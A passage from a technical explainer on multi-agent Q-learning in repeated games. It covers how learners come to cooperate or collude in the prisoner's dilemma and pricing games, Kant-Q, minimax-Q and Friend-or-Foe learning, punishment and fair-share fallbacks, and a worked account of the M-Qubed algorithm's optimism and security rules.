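The result also depends heavily on the shared table. Without exploration, two players with the same table always choose the same action, so neither ever exploits the other. The payoffs $r_{DC}$ and $r_{CD}$ don't appear in the conditions on the starting values, and the estimates would fall in the same way however tempting it was to exploit a cooperator. These payoffs matter only for the condition on $\gamma$, which determines whether the pattern could survive a defection. In this trace, the players would defect after a mismatch only because the starting values already favoured it, not because they had learned to punish defection.

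### Exploration and neural networks

With exploration, mismatches do occur. Bertrand and colleagues' second theorem covers players who choose the lower-valued action with a small probability $\epsilon$. If the learning rate $\alpha$ is small, each such choice can change an estimate only slightly, so the estimates stay close to the path they would have followed without exploration. For any probability below 1, the players reach a cooperative strategy with at least that probability if $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ are small enough. The time this takes grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

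However, the theorem also counts the alternating pattern as cooperative, even though players in that pattern cooperate only half the time. Bertrand and colleagues also ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. Cooperation was more likely when both rates were smaller. No run reached cooperation at $\epsilon = 0.2$, because win-stay, lose-shift is no longer stable with that much exploration.

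A neural network has no table of starting values to fill in, so Bertrand and colleagues first trained a small deep Q-network for 500 iterations against a partner that played at random. Defection is the best response to such a partner in every state, but because the partner cooperates half the time, the network's estimates end up well above the value of mutual defection. The network then played against itself while exploration fell from 0.5 to 0.01. It began to cooperate in some states after a mismatch, then after mutual defection, and then after mutual cooperation. Around iteration 6,000 it returned to defecting after mismatches, which completed win-stay, lose-shift. The experiment shows that the result doesn't depend on a table, though the network was still playing against itself.

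### How long does cooperation last?

Separate learners can cooperate for a long time without having reached an equilibrium. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies two learners without memory in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.8. The learners use Boltzmann exploration, which makes an action more likely the more its estimated value exceeds the other's. In one run, they started with low estimates and a leaning towards cooperation, and they cooperated for about two million steps. Cooperation then broke down, and after a phase in which one player mostly defected, both swung between cooperation and defection indefinitely.

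The cooperative phase lasts a long time because the players underestimate the value of defection. While both cooperate, the estimate for cooperation settles near $3/(1-0.8) = 15$. Defection would be worth $5 + 0.8 \times 15 = 17$ against the same partner, but the players try it so rarely that its estimate stays far too low and takes millions of steps to catch up. Goll and colleagues confirmed this with a deterministic model in which each estimate changes at a rate proportional to how often the player chooses that action.

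The cooperative phase disappeared when Goll and colleagues started the estimates around 25, the highest possible return. Whichever action a player chose soon returned less than its estimate, so the player tried both and learned that defection gave a higher return. More patience didn't help either. In their model, the learners settle down if the discount factor is below about 0.75, but then cooperate only about 23 percent of the time, and they oscillate if it is higher.

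Geng and colleagues found almost the opposite effect of optimism in learners without memory. Their learners play a donation game, in which cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other player $b$. They take the action with the higher estimate except when they explore, which they do with probability $\epsilon$. All sufficiently optimistic starts lead to a state in which the two estimates are tied and the players mostly cooperate, provided that

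$$\epsilon < 1-\sqrt{c/b}.$$

If the benefit is four times the cost, for instance, exploration has to stay below 0.5. But defection is still the better action in this state, and the players miss this only because they explore too little. The result probably differs from Goll and colleagues' because the exploration rules differ. Under Boltzmann exploration, players with nearly equal estimates choose almost at random, while Geng and colleagues' learners mostly choose the action with the higher estimate, even when the difference is tiny. In both cases, cooperation without memory depends on the learners not discovering that defection is better.

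Learners who remember the last round can have better reasons to cooperate, but if they keep exploring, they don't stay with one strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore asked which strategies are hardest to leave. A pair leaves a strategy when random fluctuations reverse the order of two estimates, which is easiest where the gap between them is smallest. With very little exploration, and with estimates scaled to per-round payoffs, the smallest gaps are proportional to

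$$\gamma(r_{CC}-r_{DD})-(r_{DC}-r_{CC})\quad\text{and}\quad r_{DD}-r_{CD}$$

for win-stay, lose-shift and constant defection respectively. Cooperation should take up most of the time when its gap is the larger one. In Bertrand and colleagues' game this requires $\gamma$ above 0.25, twice the value at which win-stay, lose-shift first becomes an equilibrium. With an exploration rate of 0.1, it requires about 0.31. In the game with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.2, the formula gives 1.5, which is impossible.

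Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with 200 million rounds per run. The rule predicted well whether cooperation or defection would dominate. Its F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, were between 0.85 and 0.95, while always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. Grim trigger was almost absent.

They also started each combination in ten different ways, including with all estimates at the highest value and with all at the lowest. Where the learners learned and explored fast enough, the starting point made almost no difference to how they eventually divided their time. With slower learning and less exploration, different starting points could still lead to different behaviour after 200 million rounds. Optimism can therefore get learners to cooperate sooner, and in a slow system this effect may last for as long as the system is observed,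 but it doesn't make cooperation more stable once they reach it.

### Optimism in markets

When the players are competing sellers, cooperation means that both keep their prices high at their customers' expense. Economists call this collusion, and Bertrand and colleagues use the same word for what their learners do. They cite evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised profit margins only if several competitors used them.

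In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) asked whether sellers would choose optimistic learners. They first trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in pairs on a pricing game with 15 price levels. They then matched policies that had not trained together and let them adapt for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Before play, each seller chose a type of policy, a learning rate and how optimistic its starting estimates should be. An optimistic start set the estimates to what collusion would earn, and a pessimistic one set them halfway between that and what competition would earn. They then looked for equilibria, where neither seller would gain by switching to another combination of these choices.

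When only optimistic starts were available, both sellers in one equilibrium chose fast learning and policies that had colluded with their training partners but were easy to exploit. Their profits were about 70 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In another equilibrium, sellers mixed these policies with more robust ones, and profits were about 50 percent of the way.

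When sellers could also choose pessimistic starts, the equilibria contained no optimistic sellers. Sellers chose pessimistic starts and robust policies, which had done well both with their training partners and against opponents trained to exploit them. The optimistic, fast-learning policy still did well on average across all the opponents in the study, but it did badly against the ones that sellers would choose. As a result, sellers colluded less, which is good for customers.

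Unequal costs also hurt collusion, even with only optimistic starts. When one seller's costs were 20 percent lower, that seller did best by competing, and collusion broke down. Luo and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by Calvano and colleagues, who gave both sellers the same learning settings and found a collusion level of 76 percent even when one seller's costs were twice the other's. Much of the cooperation in such experiments may therefore depend on the sellers using matching algorithms, which rivals would have little reason to choose on their own.

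### Learning only from matching actions

Bharadwaj and colleagues' own method, Kant-Q, drops the need for optimism and changes what the learner estimates. Each agent asks what would happen if everyone did the same as it does. After each round it learns whether all agents chose the same action $a$, and only if they did does it update its table:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right)$$

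Friend-Q maximizes over all joint actions, including the one where it defects and the other player cooperates. Kant-Q excludes such combinations, so in the prisoner's dilemma it compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues' players made the same comparison because they shared a table and never explored. Kant-Q builds the comparison into the algorithm, so its agents make it even with separate tables and random starting values.

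This also solves the moving-target problem. The other agents' behaviour affects how often an agent updates its table, but not what the updates average to, so the convergence proof for a single Q-learner applies. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove this for symmetric games, where all players have the same actions and interchangeable roles. Every agent's table converges to the same values if the agents keep matching on every action in every state and their learning rates shrink suitably. The resulting policy is the one each agent would most want everyone to follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, Kant-Q learned to cooperate in all five runs, while independent Q-learners learned to defect.

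Another test used a simulated fishery, a lake whose stock doubles each month up to a limit. If every agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake stays full. Kant-Q agents found this solution in groups of 5 and of 200, and each caught 120 tons over a year. Independent Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month and caught 20 tons each. But the Kant-Q agents needed a shared random seed so that they all explored the same action at the same time. When five agents explored independently, their actions rarely matched, and the lake lasted 5.4 months on average.

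Strangers can't be expected to share a random seed, or to use Kant-Q at all. Against a player who always defects, a trained Kant-Q agent keeps cooperating, because it learns nothing from rounds in which their actions differ. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.2, it would get 0 a round, less than the 0.2 it could guarantee by defecting. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest testing whether the other agents reason the same way, and falling back to a best response if they don't.

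## What can a learner fall back on, and what does each fallback protect?

When an attempt at cooperation fails, the obvious fallback is the maximin strategy. Where this strategy is a mixture of actions, finding it takes a small calculation. Crandall and Goodrich give an example in which the players' interests are fully shared, so both receive the number in the cell:

| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
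|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 1 | 0 |
| **Row plays b** | 0 | 0.5 |

If Row plays a with probability $p$, it earns $p$ on average against c and $0.5(1-p)$ against d. Raising $p$ helps against c and hurts against d, so the guarantee is highest where the two are equal, at $p = 1/3$. Row then plays a, the better action, only one time in three and earns 1/3 on average whatever Column does. It must play b more often because a match on b earns only half as much.

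With more actions the same calculation becomes a linear program, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly:

$$\max_{\pi,\,v}\; v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a,b)\ge v \;\text{ for every } b,\qquad \sum_a \pi(a)=1,\qquad \pi(a)\ge 0.$$

There is one constraint for each action $b$ of the other player, and $v$ is the payoff that the strategy $\pi$ guarantees against all of them. The learner needs to know only its own payoffs. If there are several other players, Crandall and Goodrich treat them as one opponent, which covers the case where they coordinate against the learner.

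If both players in the shared-interest game fall back, they match on the better pair of actions one time in nine and on the other pair four times in nine. Each then earns $1/9 + 0.5 \times 4/9 = 1/3$, although each could have earned 1. They may also find it hard to leave the fallback. Against a Row that plays a one time in three, Column earns 1/3 from either c or d, so its experience gives it no reason to prefer c, the action that could lead to a payoff of 1. Even if Column plays c every round, Row still earns 1/3 until it abandons the fallback.

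### Minimax-Q

A game with many states has no single payoff table to solve, because an action also affects which state comes next. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, showed how a Q-learner can learn a maximin strategy in this setting. The method, minimax-Q, is for two players with directly opposed interests. It keeps an estimate for each joint action in each state and updates it by

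$$Q(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma V(s')\right),\qquad V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{b}\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,b).$$

Minimax-Q values the next state by what the learner can guarantee there, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses the value of the best action. After each move, the learner updates one Q-value estimate, treats the estimates for that state as the payoff table of a one-round game, and solves the linear program above to get both a strategy for the state and the state's value.

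This removes much of the moving-target problem, because the value of a state depends on the worst the other player could do, not on how often they have done it. Littman had no convergence proof in 1994. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit one to Littman and Szepesvári in 1996. Their proof covers any zero-sum game, under the same conditions on exploration and learning rates as the proof for ordinary Q-learning, except that the learner must see every joint action, not just try each of its own. The proof works because, as Rawat explains, the minimax calculation multiplies the largest error in the values by at most $\gamma$.

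Littman tested the method on a small version of soccer, played on a grid of four by five squares. A player who moves into an occupied square loses the ball to the player standing there, so a defender who can predict the attacker's moves can block them forever. The attacker therefore has to randomise. Two minimax-Q learners and two ordinary Q-learners trained for a million steps each. Littman then froze their strategies and trained a new "challenger" to beat each one:

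| Method | Training partner | Games won against a hand-written player | Games won against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Another minimax-Q learner | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random player | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Another Q-learner | 76.3% | 0% |

A Q-learner did best against the hand-written player because, by luck, it had learned a defence that this player could not get past. It then lost every completed game against a challenger trained to beat it. The minimax-Q strategies did much better against their own challengers but still won less than half their games. A fully converged strategy would have won half, so a million training steps were not enough for convergence.

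The guarantee depends on how much of the game the learner has seen, which the opponent partly controls. Littman, in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, notes that an uncooperative opponent can keep minimax-Q in a small part of the game, leaving it to play very badly elsewhere. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, point out that a maximin strategy calculated from learned estimates may not be the game's actual maximin strategy. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) reports that there is little work on how close minimax-Q gets to the minimax solution in finite time.

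Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, measured the problem in a scenario from Atlatl, a turn-based war game, with about a billion states, far too many to explore. When learning stopped early, the red side's strategy earned less than its estimates had predicted against some of 16 hand-written opponents. A single player who stops early still gets an accurate value for its learned strategy. This fails with an opponent, who can steer the game into states where the estimates are wrong. Anderson and colleagues therefore included the 16 opponents in training. After about 500,000 games, both sides' estimates held against all 16, but the guarantee doesn't cover any other opponent.

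Even with perfect estimates, minimax-Q never exploits a weak opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, it keeps randomising between rock, paper and scissors and breaks even, though paper would win every round. The soccer results include a milder case. All four strategies won more than 99 percent of their games against a random player, but the Q-learner trained against that player finished 11,300 games in 100,000 steps, compared with 6,500 for the minimax-Q learner with the same training.

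Minimax-Q undervalues cooperation even with a friendly partner. In the shared-interest game with $\gamma = 0.9$, the guaranteed 1/3 a round has a discounted total of 3.33, so minimax-Q's estimate for a match on the better actions converges to $1 + 0.9 \times 3.33 = 4$. With a partner who reliably plays c, that match is worth 10. The estimate stays too low because minimax-Q values all later rounds at the guaranteed 1/3, however often the partner cooperates.

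### Friend or foe

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, combined this cautious way of valuing a state with an optimistic one. The learner labels the other player a friend or a foe and then uses

$$V(s)=\max_{a,b}Q(s,a,b)\;\text{ for a friend},\qquad V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{b}\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(s,a,b)\;\text{ for a foe}.$$

The foe version is minimax-Q, and the friend version is Friend-Q. Friend-Q learners always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. In the shared-interest game, Friend-Q plays a, which earns 1 if the partner plays c and 0 if the partner plays d. Minimax-Q earns 1/3 whether the partner plays c or d.

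Both versions always converge, according to Rawat, but the learner has to know in advance which label is right, because the update never corrects a wrong one. According to Shoham and colleagues, the friend version needs a joint action that gives every player its highest payoff, and the foe version needs a saddle point, an equilibrium at which neither player is worse off if the other deviates. These conditions have to hold for the learner's estimates throughout learning, which is hard to check beforehand. Shoham and colleagues also found few natural examples outside games of purely shared or purely opposed interests.

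In the game that opened this discussion, Friend-Q picks action a for Row because it could yield 1.0, and the foe version picks a because it guarantees 0.3. If Column's interests are mixed, Row needs to try b to reach the compromise worth 0.7, but it won't do so whether it treats Column as a friend or a foe.

*Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018) replaces the two labels with a continuous scale from fully adversarial to fully friendly. The scale allows for mixed cases, but someone still has to choose a point on it, and the paper describes detecting friends and foes from raw data as poorly understood.

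### Protecting oneself and punishing the other player

The maximin strategy protects the learner's own payoff, and any effect on the other player is incidental. In a zero-sum game the effect is as harsh as possible, since whatever the learner keeps, the other player loses. In the prisoner's dilemma, too, defecting both guarantees the learner 0.2 and limits the other player to 0.2. It is then easy to think of the safe strategy as a punishment for not cooperating. But a punishment is the solution to a different problem, which involves the other player's payoffs $r_j$:

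$$\pi_i^{\text{punish}}=\arg\min_{\pi_i}\max_{a_j} r_j(\pi_i,a_j)$$

The learner looks for the strategy that leaves the other player worst off even when that player responds as well as it can. In the game of Chicken, this strategy is the opposite of the safe one. Each player can yield or refuse to yield, and Crandall and Goodrich use these payoffs, with the learner's first:

| | Other player yields | Other player refuses |
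|---|---|---|
| **Learner yields** | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.33, 1 |
| **Learner refuses** | 1, 0.33 | 0, 0 |

If the learner yields with probability $p$, it earns $1-0.16p$ against a player who yields and $0.33p$ against one who refuses. The second payoff is always lower and is highest at $p=1$, so the maximin strategy is to yield every time, which guarantees 0.33. To punish the other player, the learner has to refuse every time. The other player can then get at most 0.33, by yielding.

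If both players fall back on self-protection, both yield and get 0.84, which is also the Nash bargaining solution. If only the learner does this and always yields, its opponent gets 1 by refusing and 0.84 by yielding. Even a plain Q-learner with no information about the learner's payoffs will find that refusing is better, and it then has no incentive to stop. The learner gets 0.33 a round, which is exactly the maximin value it was guaranteed, but less than half of what it would get if both yielded.

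Some strategies are designed to exploit this opening. Zawadzki and colleagues describe one called "determined" or "bully", which computes the equilibria of the one-round game, picks the one that is best for itself, and plays its part of that equilibrium in every round, leaving the other player to adapt. In Chicken, a bully refuses to yield, and a learner that protects itself by yielding gives the bully the highest payoff in the game.

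A threat to punish changes the calculation. Suppose both players have been yielding, and the other player considers refusing. If the learner would respond by refusing forever, the other player gets 1 once and at most 0.33 a round afterwards. Continuing to yield is at least as good for it if

$$\frac{0.84}{1-\gamma}\;\ge\;1+\frac{0.33\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

or $\gamma \ge 0.16/0.67 \approx 0.24$, which takes very little patience. If the learner would respond by yielding, the other player gets 1 every round, and no discount factor makes cooperation worthwhile. A learner whose only fallback is self-protection therefore cannot always sustain the folk theorem's cooperative equilibria.

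But if the other player keeps refusing despite the punishment, both get 0, and the learner gets 0.33 a round less than it could guarantee itself. A learner that punishes forever is therefore not secure. A learner also behaves just like a bully while it is punishing, so two learners that answer refusal with refusal can end up with 0 each after a single misunderstanding. Punishing for a limited time keeps the learner secure, for the same reason that limiting the number of failed attempts to cooperate does.

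### Enforcing a fair share

A learner can also punish just enough that exploiting it brings no gain. In Chicken, a player who always refuses earns 1 when the learner yields and 0 when it doesn't. If the learner refuses 16 percent of the time, that player averages 0.84, the same as from mutual yielding. If the learner refuses slightly more often, constant refusal becomes the worse choice. Against such a player, the learner averages $0.84\times0.33\approx0.28$, so it loses about 0.05 a round instead of the 0.33 it would lose with full punishment. This average is still below its maximin value, so the learner can't punish this way forever and remain secure, but it can continue about six times as long for the same total loss.

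Powers and Shoham published the Manipulator algorithm in 2005. As Crandall and Goodrich describe it, Manipulator first calculates a fair share, the Nash bargaining solution, and tries to enforce it for a set number of rounds. If the other player learns its part, the arrangement continues. If not, Manipulator switches to a rule similar to fictitious play, in which a player plays a best response to the mix of actions the other player has used so far. If that earns less than the maximin value, Manipulator falls back on the maximin strategy. A later algorithm, LAFF, also enforces a fair share.

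The three fallbacks require different knowledge:

| Fallback | What it achieves | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | The learner gets at least its maximin value | Its own payoffs |
| Punishment | The other player gets at most its maximin value | The other player's payoffs |
| Enforcing a fair share | The other player gains nothing by taking more than its share | Both players' payoffs, and a rule for what is fair |

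A learner that doesn't know its own payoffs can learn them with minimax-Q, as long as it sees the other player's actions. To learn a punishment the same way, it would also have to see the other player's rewards.

A learner that sees only its own payoffs can protect itself but can't tell whether doing so punishes anyone. If the other player's payoffs in Chicken were one minus the learner's, the game would be purely competitive, and yielding would be the harshest punishment available. With the actual payoffs, yielding lets the other player earn 1. The learner's own payoffs are the same in both games.

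Crandall and Goodrich suggest that Manipulator could use its actions in the first rounds to communicate its payoff table to the other player. Two copies of Manipulator could then work out the bargaining solution and proceed as before. With other kinds of player, Crandall and Goodrich expect that Manipulator would mostly act like a secure version of fictitious play and have difficulty reaching compromises in some important games.

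## How does M-Qubed combine optimism with a safety fallback?

In each round, M-Qubed (short for "Max or Minimax Q-learning") plays either the action with the highest estimate or its maximin strategy. The maximin strategy is a self-protective fallback, the only kind M-Qubed can calculate, because it observes the other players' actions but not their payoffs. Its estimates start so high that it tries many joint outcomes before it settles on one. Crandall and Goodrich published one version in 2005 and another in 2011. Both search for cooperation in much the same way but use different rules to determine that the search has failed.

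Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich, in *Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information*, classified 15 algorithms for repeated games. Only M-Qubed and Godfather, a strategy similar to tit-for-tat, both start with optimistic values and take future rewards into account.

### State, starting values and updates

In the 2011 version, M-Qubed's state is the last $\omega$ joint actions. Crandall and Goodrich mostly use $\omega = 1$, which again gives four states and eight estimates in the prisoner's dilemma. M-Qubed also needs its own payoff table before play begins, to compute its maximin value.

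With one round of memory, M-Qubed can learn good replies to many strategies, but not all. Crandall (2005), in *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games*, gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma. M-Qubed can learn the best reply to tit-for-tat, and to a more forgiving version that defects only after two defections in a row. If the version defects only after three in a row, the best reply is to defect twice, cooperate once and repeat. M-Qubed would have to act differently after its first and second defections, but with one round of memory it is in the same state after both. A longer memory fixes this, but three rounds require 64 states.

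With payoffs between 0 and 1, the highest possible discounted return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and every estimate starts there. At Crandall and Goodrich's setting of $\gamma = 0.95$, the starting value is 20. After each round, M-Qubed updates one estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\right],\qquad V(s')=\sum_b \pi(s',b)\,Q(s',b).$$

The only difference from ordinary Q-learning is in $V(s')$, the value of the next state. M-Qubed averages its estimates for that state, weighted by the probability $\pi(s',b)$ that it will play each action, whereas Q-learning takes the highest estimate. This on-policy update is called Sarsa. The two methods agree when M-Qubed plays one action for certain, but not when it randomises. Suppose it plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, and its estimates for them in some state are 9.9, 9.0 and 8.1. Q-learning would value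 the state at 9.9, though M-Qubed can expect only 9.0.

Because the estimates start this high, M-Qubed searches by lowering them, and it can stop when some pattern of play returns as much as the highest estimate. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.2, steady mutual cooperation is worth $0.6/0.05 = 12$, taking turns at exploiting each other is worth about 10, and mutual defection is worth 4. If two copies of M-Qubed start at 20, their falling estimates match the value of mutual cooperation first. If one player keeps exploiting the other, the exploiter gets more than 12, but this can't last, because the exploited player's estimates keep falling until that player tries something else.

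The same procedure also suits the opening example, in which Row cannot tell which of three games it is playing. The best Row can hope for is 20 if interests are shared, 14 if they are mixed, and 6 if they are opposed. Row doesn't have to know which applies, because it starts at 20 and comes down only as far as Column's behaviour makes necessary.

Crandall and Goodrich admit that discounting doesn't quite fit the goal of a high long-run average. They use it because it keeps the totals finite and gives less weight to distant payoffs, which are hard to predict while the other players are still learning. They also keep the learning rate constant, because a shrinking rate would make M-Qubed slower to adapt as the others change.

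### When M-Qubed explores

The starting values do most of the exploring. M-Qubed adds random actions only when it seems to be stuck. It looks for the states whose estimates are at or close to the highest in the whole table, and checks whether it has visited any of them recently. "Recently" means within as many rounds as there are states, so four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. If it has, it doesn't explore. If it hasn't, it picks an action at random with probability

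$$\eta = 0.04\times\frac{1000}{1000+n},$$

where $n$ is the number of visits to its most visited state. The rate starts at 4 percent and falls to 2 percent after 1,000 visits.

Two copies of M-Qubed that have settled on mutual cooperation keep revisiting the state with the highest estimate, so they stop exploring. This helps cooperation last, because an exploratory defection could provoke retaliation or teach the player that defecting is worthwhile. Two copies that have settled on mutual defection keep exploring while another state still has an estimate of 12 or more. Crandall compares this to satisficing, in which a player stops searching once its results are good enough. M-Qubed's results are good enough when it regularly returns to one of the states with the highest estimates.

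### Two fallbacks

M-Qubed can fall back on its maximin strategy for two separate reasons. The first is that its estimates have become too low. Playing the maximin strategy forever is worth at least $v^{MM}/(1-\gamma)$, where $v^{MM}$ is the maximin value. Crandall and Goodrich's best-response rule compares this number with the highest estimate in the current state:

$$\text{play}\;\begin{cases}\text{the action with the highest estimate} & \text{if } \max_a Q(s,a) > \dfrac{v^{MM}}{1-\gamma}\\[2mm] \text{the maximin strategy} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

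M-Qubed applies this fallback state by state and keeps updating its estimates while it plays the maximin strategy. If better results raise an estimate above the threshold again, M-Qubed goes back to playing a single action.

The rule also determines whether M-Qubed is predictable. Many algorithms can learn any mixture of actions, but M-Qubed considers only its single actions and the maximin strategy, which may be a mixture. It therefore behaves consistently with partners who might cooperate, but soon randomises against an opponent in rock, paper, scissors.

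But the estimates may be wrong. A clever opponent could keep them high while it exploits M-Qubed, so the second fallback uses actual payoffs instead. M-Qubed keeps track of its accumulated loss, the amount by which its total payoff so far falls short of the maximin value:

$$L(t)=\max\left(0,\; t\left[v^{MM}-\bar r(t)\right]\right),$$

where $\bar r(t)$ is its average payoff up to round $t$. The designer chooses a loss tolerance $L^{tol}$. If the loss ever reaches it, M-Qubed plays the maximin strategy in every round from then on and never explores again.

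$L(t)$ accumulates from the first round, so earlier gains offset later losses. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, M-Qubed has earned 400 points more than its maximin value would have given it over those rounds. If its partner then turned hostile, M-Qubed would have to lose those 400 points plus the full tolerance before the permanent fallback took effect. Until then, only ordinary learning and the reversible fallback would protect it.

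Crandall and Goodrich combine the two by mixing the best-response rule with a cautious rule, which M-Qubed uses with probability

$$\beta=\left(\frac{L(t)}{L^{tol}}\right)^{10}$$

until the loss reaches the tolerance, and with probability 1 afterwards. They chose the tenth power by trial so that M-Qubed would rarely use the cautious rule early in the game.

In the published formulas, the cautious rule plays the maximin strategy only after the loss has reached the tolerance. Until then, it plays the action with the highest estimate, even if that estimate is below the threshold. A rising $\beta$ therefore changes nothing in states where the highest estimate is above the threshold. Where it is below, M-Qubed sometimes plays the single action with the highest estimate when the best-response rule would have chosen the maximin strategy. Crandall and Goodrich describe the mixture as a gradual move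 towards caution, but that would require a cautious rule that plays the maximin strategy from the start. The security proof holds either way because it depends only on what happens after the loss reaches the tolerance.

The safety half of M-Qubed needs more information than the optimistic half. Crandall and colleagues show this with R-lopars, a closely related algorithm for players who cannot see the others' actions. R-lopars plays randomly for 50 to 100 rounds to find its highest payoff, then starts its estimates at the corresponding return. Its state is its own last action and payoff, which give a good idea of what the others did. But it cannot build a payoff table, so it has no maximin strategy and neither of M-Qubed's fallbacks.

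### Choosing the learning rate

If M-Qubed learns too slowly, it uses up its tolerance while its estimates are still unrealistic. If it learns too fast, its estimates drop before its partner has had time to learn. Crandall and Goodrich choose the learning rate $\alpha$ so that the estimates reach the threshold just as the loss reaches the tolerance.

To calculate this, they assume that M-Qubed earns $v^{MM}-\zeta$ in every round, slightly less than its maximin value $v^{MM}$. They also assume that it updates all its estimates equally often, and that the next state's value is about equal to the estimate being updated. Its payoff relative to $v^{MM}-\zeta$ is then 0 each round, so every update multiplies an estimate, measured on the same scale, by $1-\alpha(1-\gamma)$. On this scale, the estimates start at $(1-v^{MM}+\zeta)/(1-\gamma)$ and have to fall to $\zeta/(1-\gamma)$.

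At a loss of $\zeta$ per round, the tolerance lasts $L^{tol}/\zeta$ rounds. With $|A|$ actions and $|H|$ states, each estimate gets $L^{tol}/(\zeta|A||H|)$ updates in that time. Solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha=\frac{1-\left(\dfrac{\zeta}{1-v^{MM}+\zeta}\right)^{\zeta|A||H|/L^{tol}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

In their experiments, Crandall and Goodrich drew $\zeta$ at random between 0.05 and 0.1 for each game and set the tolerance to $500\,|A||H|\,\zeta$. The exponent is then 1/500, so by this calculation every estimate gets 500 updates, whatever the size of the game. They expect real play to violate the assumptions and treat the formula as a rough guide.

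### The prisoner's dilemma, worked through

With $\gamma = 0.95$, $\zeta = 0.1$ and one round of memory, the settings for the prisoner's dilemma are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value of every estimate | $1/0.05$ | 20 |
| Threshold for the reversible fallback | $0.2/0.05$ | 4 |
| Loss tolerance | $500\times 2\times 4\times 0.1$ | 400 |
| Learning rate | $\left(1-(0.1/0.9)^{1/500}\right)/0.05$ | 0.088 |

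A loss of 0.1 per round uses up the tolerance in 4,000 rounds, while the estimates fall from 20 to 4. The probability of using the cautious rule is about 0.001 when the total loss is 200 (half the tolerance), 0.03 when it is 280, and 0.35 when it is 360 (nine tenths of the tolerance).

Against a partner who always defects, M-Qubed probably never reaches the permanent fallback. It can only visit the two states in which the partner has just defected, and the four estimates there fall together. Each attempt to cooperate loses 0.2 points. By a rough calculation with these settings, M-Qubed would make about 850 attempts and lose about 170 points before defection clearly looked better.

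The two other states, in which the partner has just cooperated, keep their starting value of 20 because M-Qubed never reaches them. M-Qubed therefore never stops exploring, but its exploration rate falls so quickly that it loses only about 23 more points over 300,000 rounds. The total loss is just under half the tolerance. Ordinary learning is therefore enough against a partner that always defects, and the permanent fallback matters mainly against opponents whose behaviour keeps M-Qubed's estimates wrong.

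A lower tolerance limits the loss but makes the search cruder. With a tolerance of 100, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.35, and each estimate gets only 125 updates. Below a tolerance of about 34, the learning rate would have to exceed 1, so an update would overshoot its target.

### The 2005 version

The earlier version has no loss tolerance and no permanent fallback. It doesn't need its payoff table in advance, because it estimates its highest payoff and its maximin strategy during an initial period and refines these estimates as it plays. Bouzy, Métivier and Pellier (2018), in *Hedging Algorithms and Repeated Matrix Games*, gave their implementation the payoff table from the start.

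This version chooses between the best-response rule described above and a rule based on M-Qubed's average payoff so far. Under the second rule, M-Qubed plays the action with the highest estimate if its average payoff is above the maximin value, and otherwise plays the maximin strategy. This rule is safe but slow to react. It may keep M-Qubed on the maximin strategy after a bad start even when something better is available, and if M-Qubed starts well, an opponent may exploit it for a long time before the average falls to the maximin value.

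M-Qubed learns which rule to trust by means of a weight $w$ that starts at 0. After each round, it updates the weight by

$$w\leftarrow\begin{cases} w+\lambda\,(r-v^{MM}) & \text{if it used the average rule}\\ w-\lambda\,(r-v^{MM}) & \text{if it used the best-response rule.}\end{cases}$$

The probability of using the average rule is the weight $w$, cut off at 0 and 1. The weight shifts toward a rule when that rule earns more than the maximin value and away from it when it earns less. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, Crandall and Goodrich's settings give $\lambda = 0.001$, so a failed attempt to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma moves the weight by only 0.0002. If the best-response rule chose every action, moving the weight from 0 to 1 would take 5,000 such attempts, and the agent would lose 1,000 points.

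This version fixes the learning rate at 0.1. When Crandall and Goodrich varied the settings for two copies playing the prisoner's dilemma, low learning rates and high discount factors gave better results. Crandall adds that a copy that learned more slowly than its partner sometimes earned much more, presumably because its estimates stayed high until the partner had accepted lower payoffs.

Crandall and Goodrich also proved that the 2005 version is secure, but the proof is harder because M-Qubed can switch back and forth forever. While the weight stays at or below 0, or at or above 1, each change in the weight is proportional to a gain or loss, so the total loss has a fixed limit. While the weight is between 0 and 1, exploitation raises it on average, towards the average rule. M-Qubed can lose a little each time the weight crosses 0 or 1, so the proof also has to show that these crossings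 become rarer over time.

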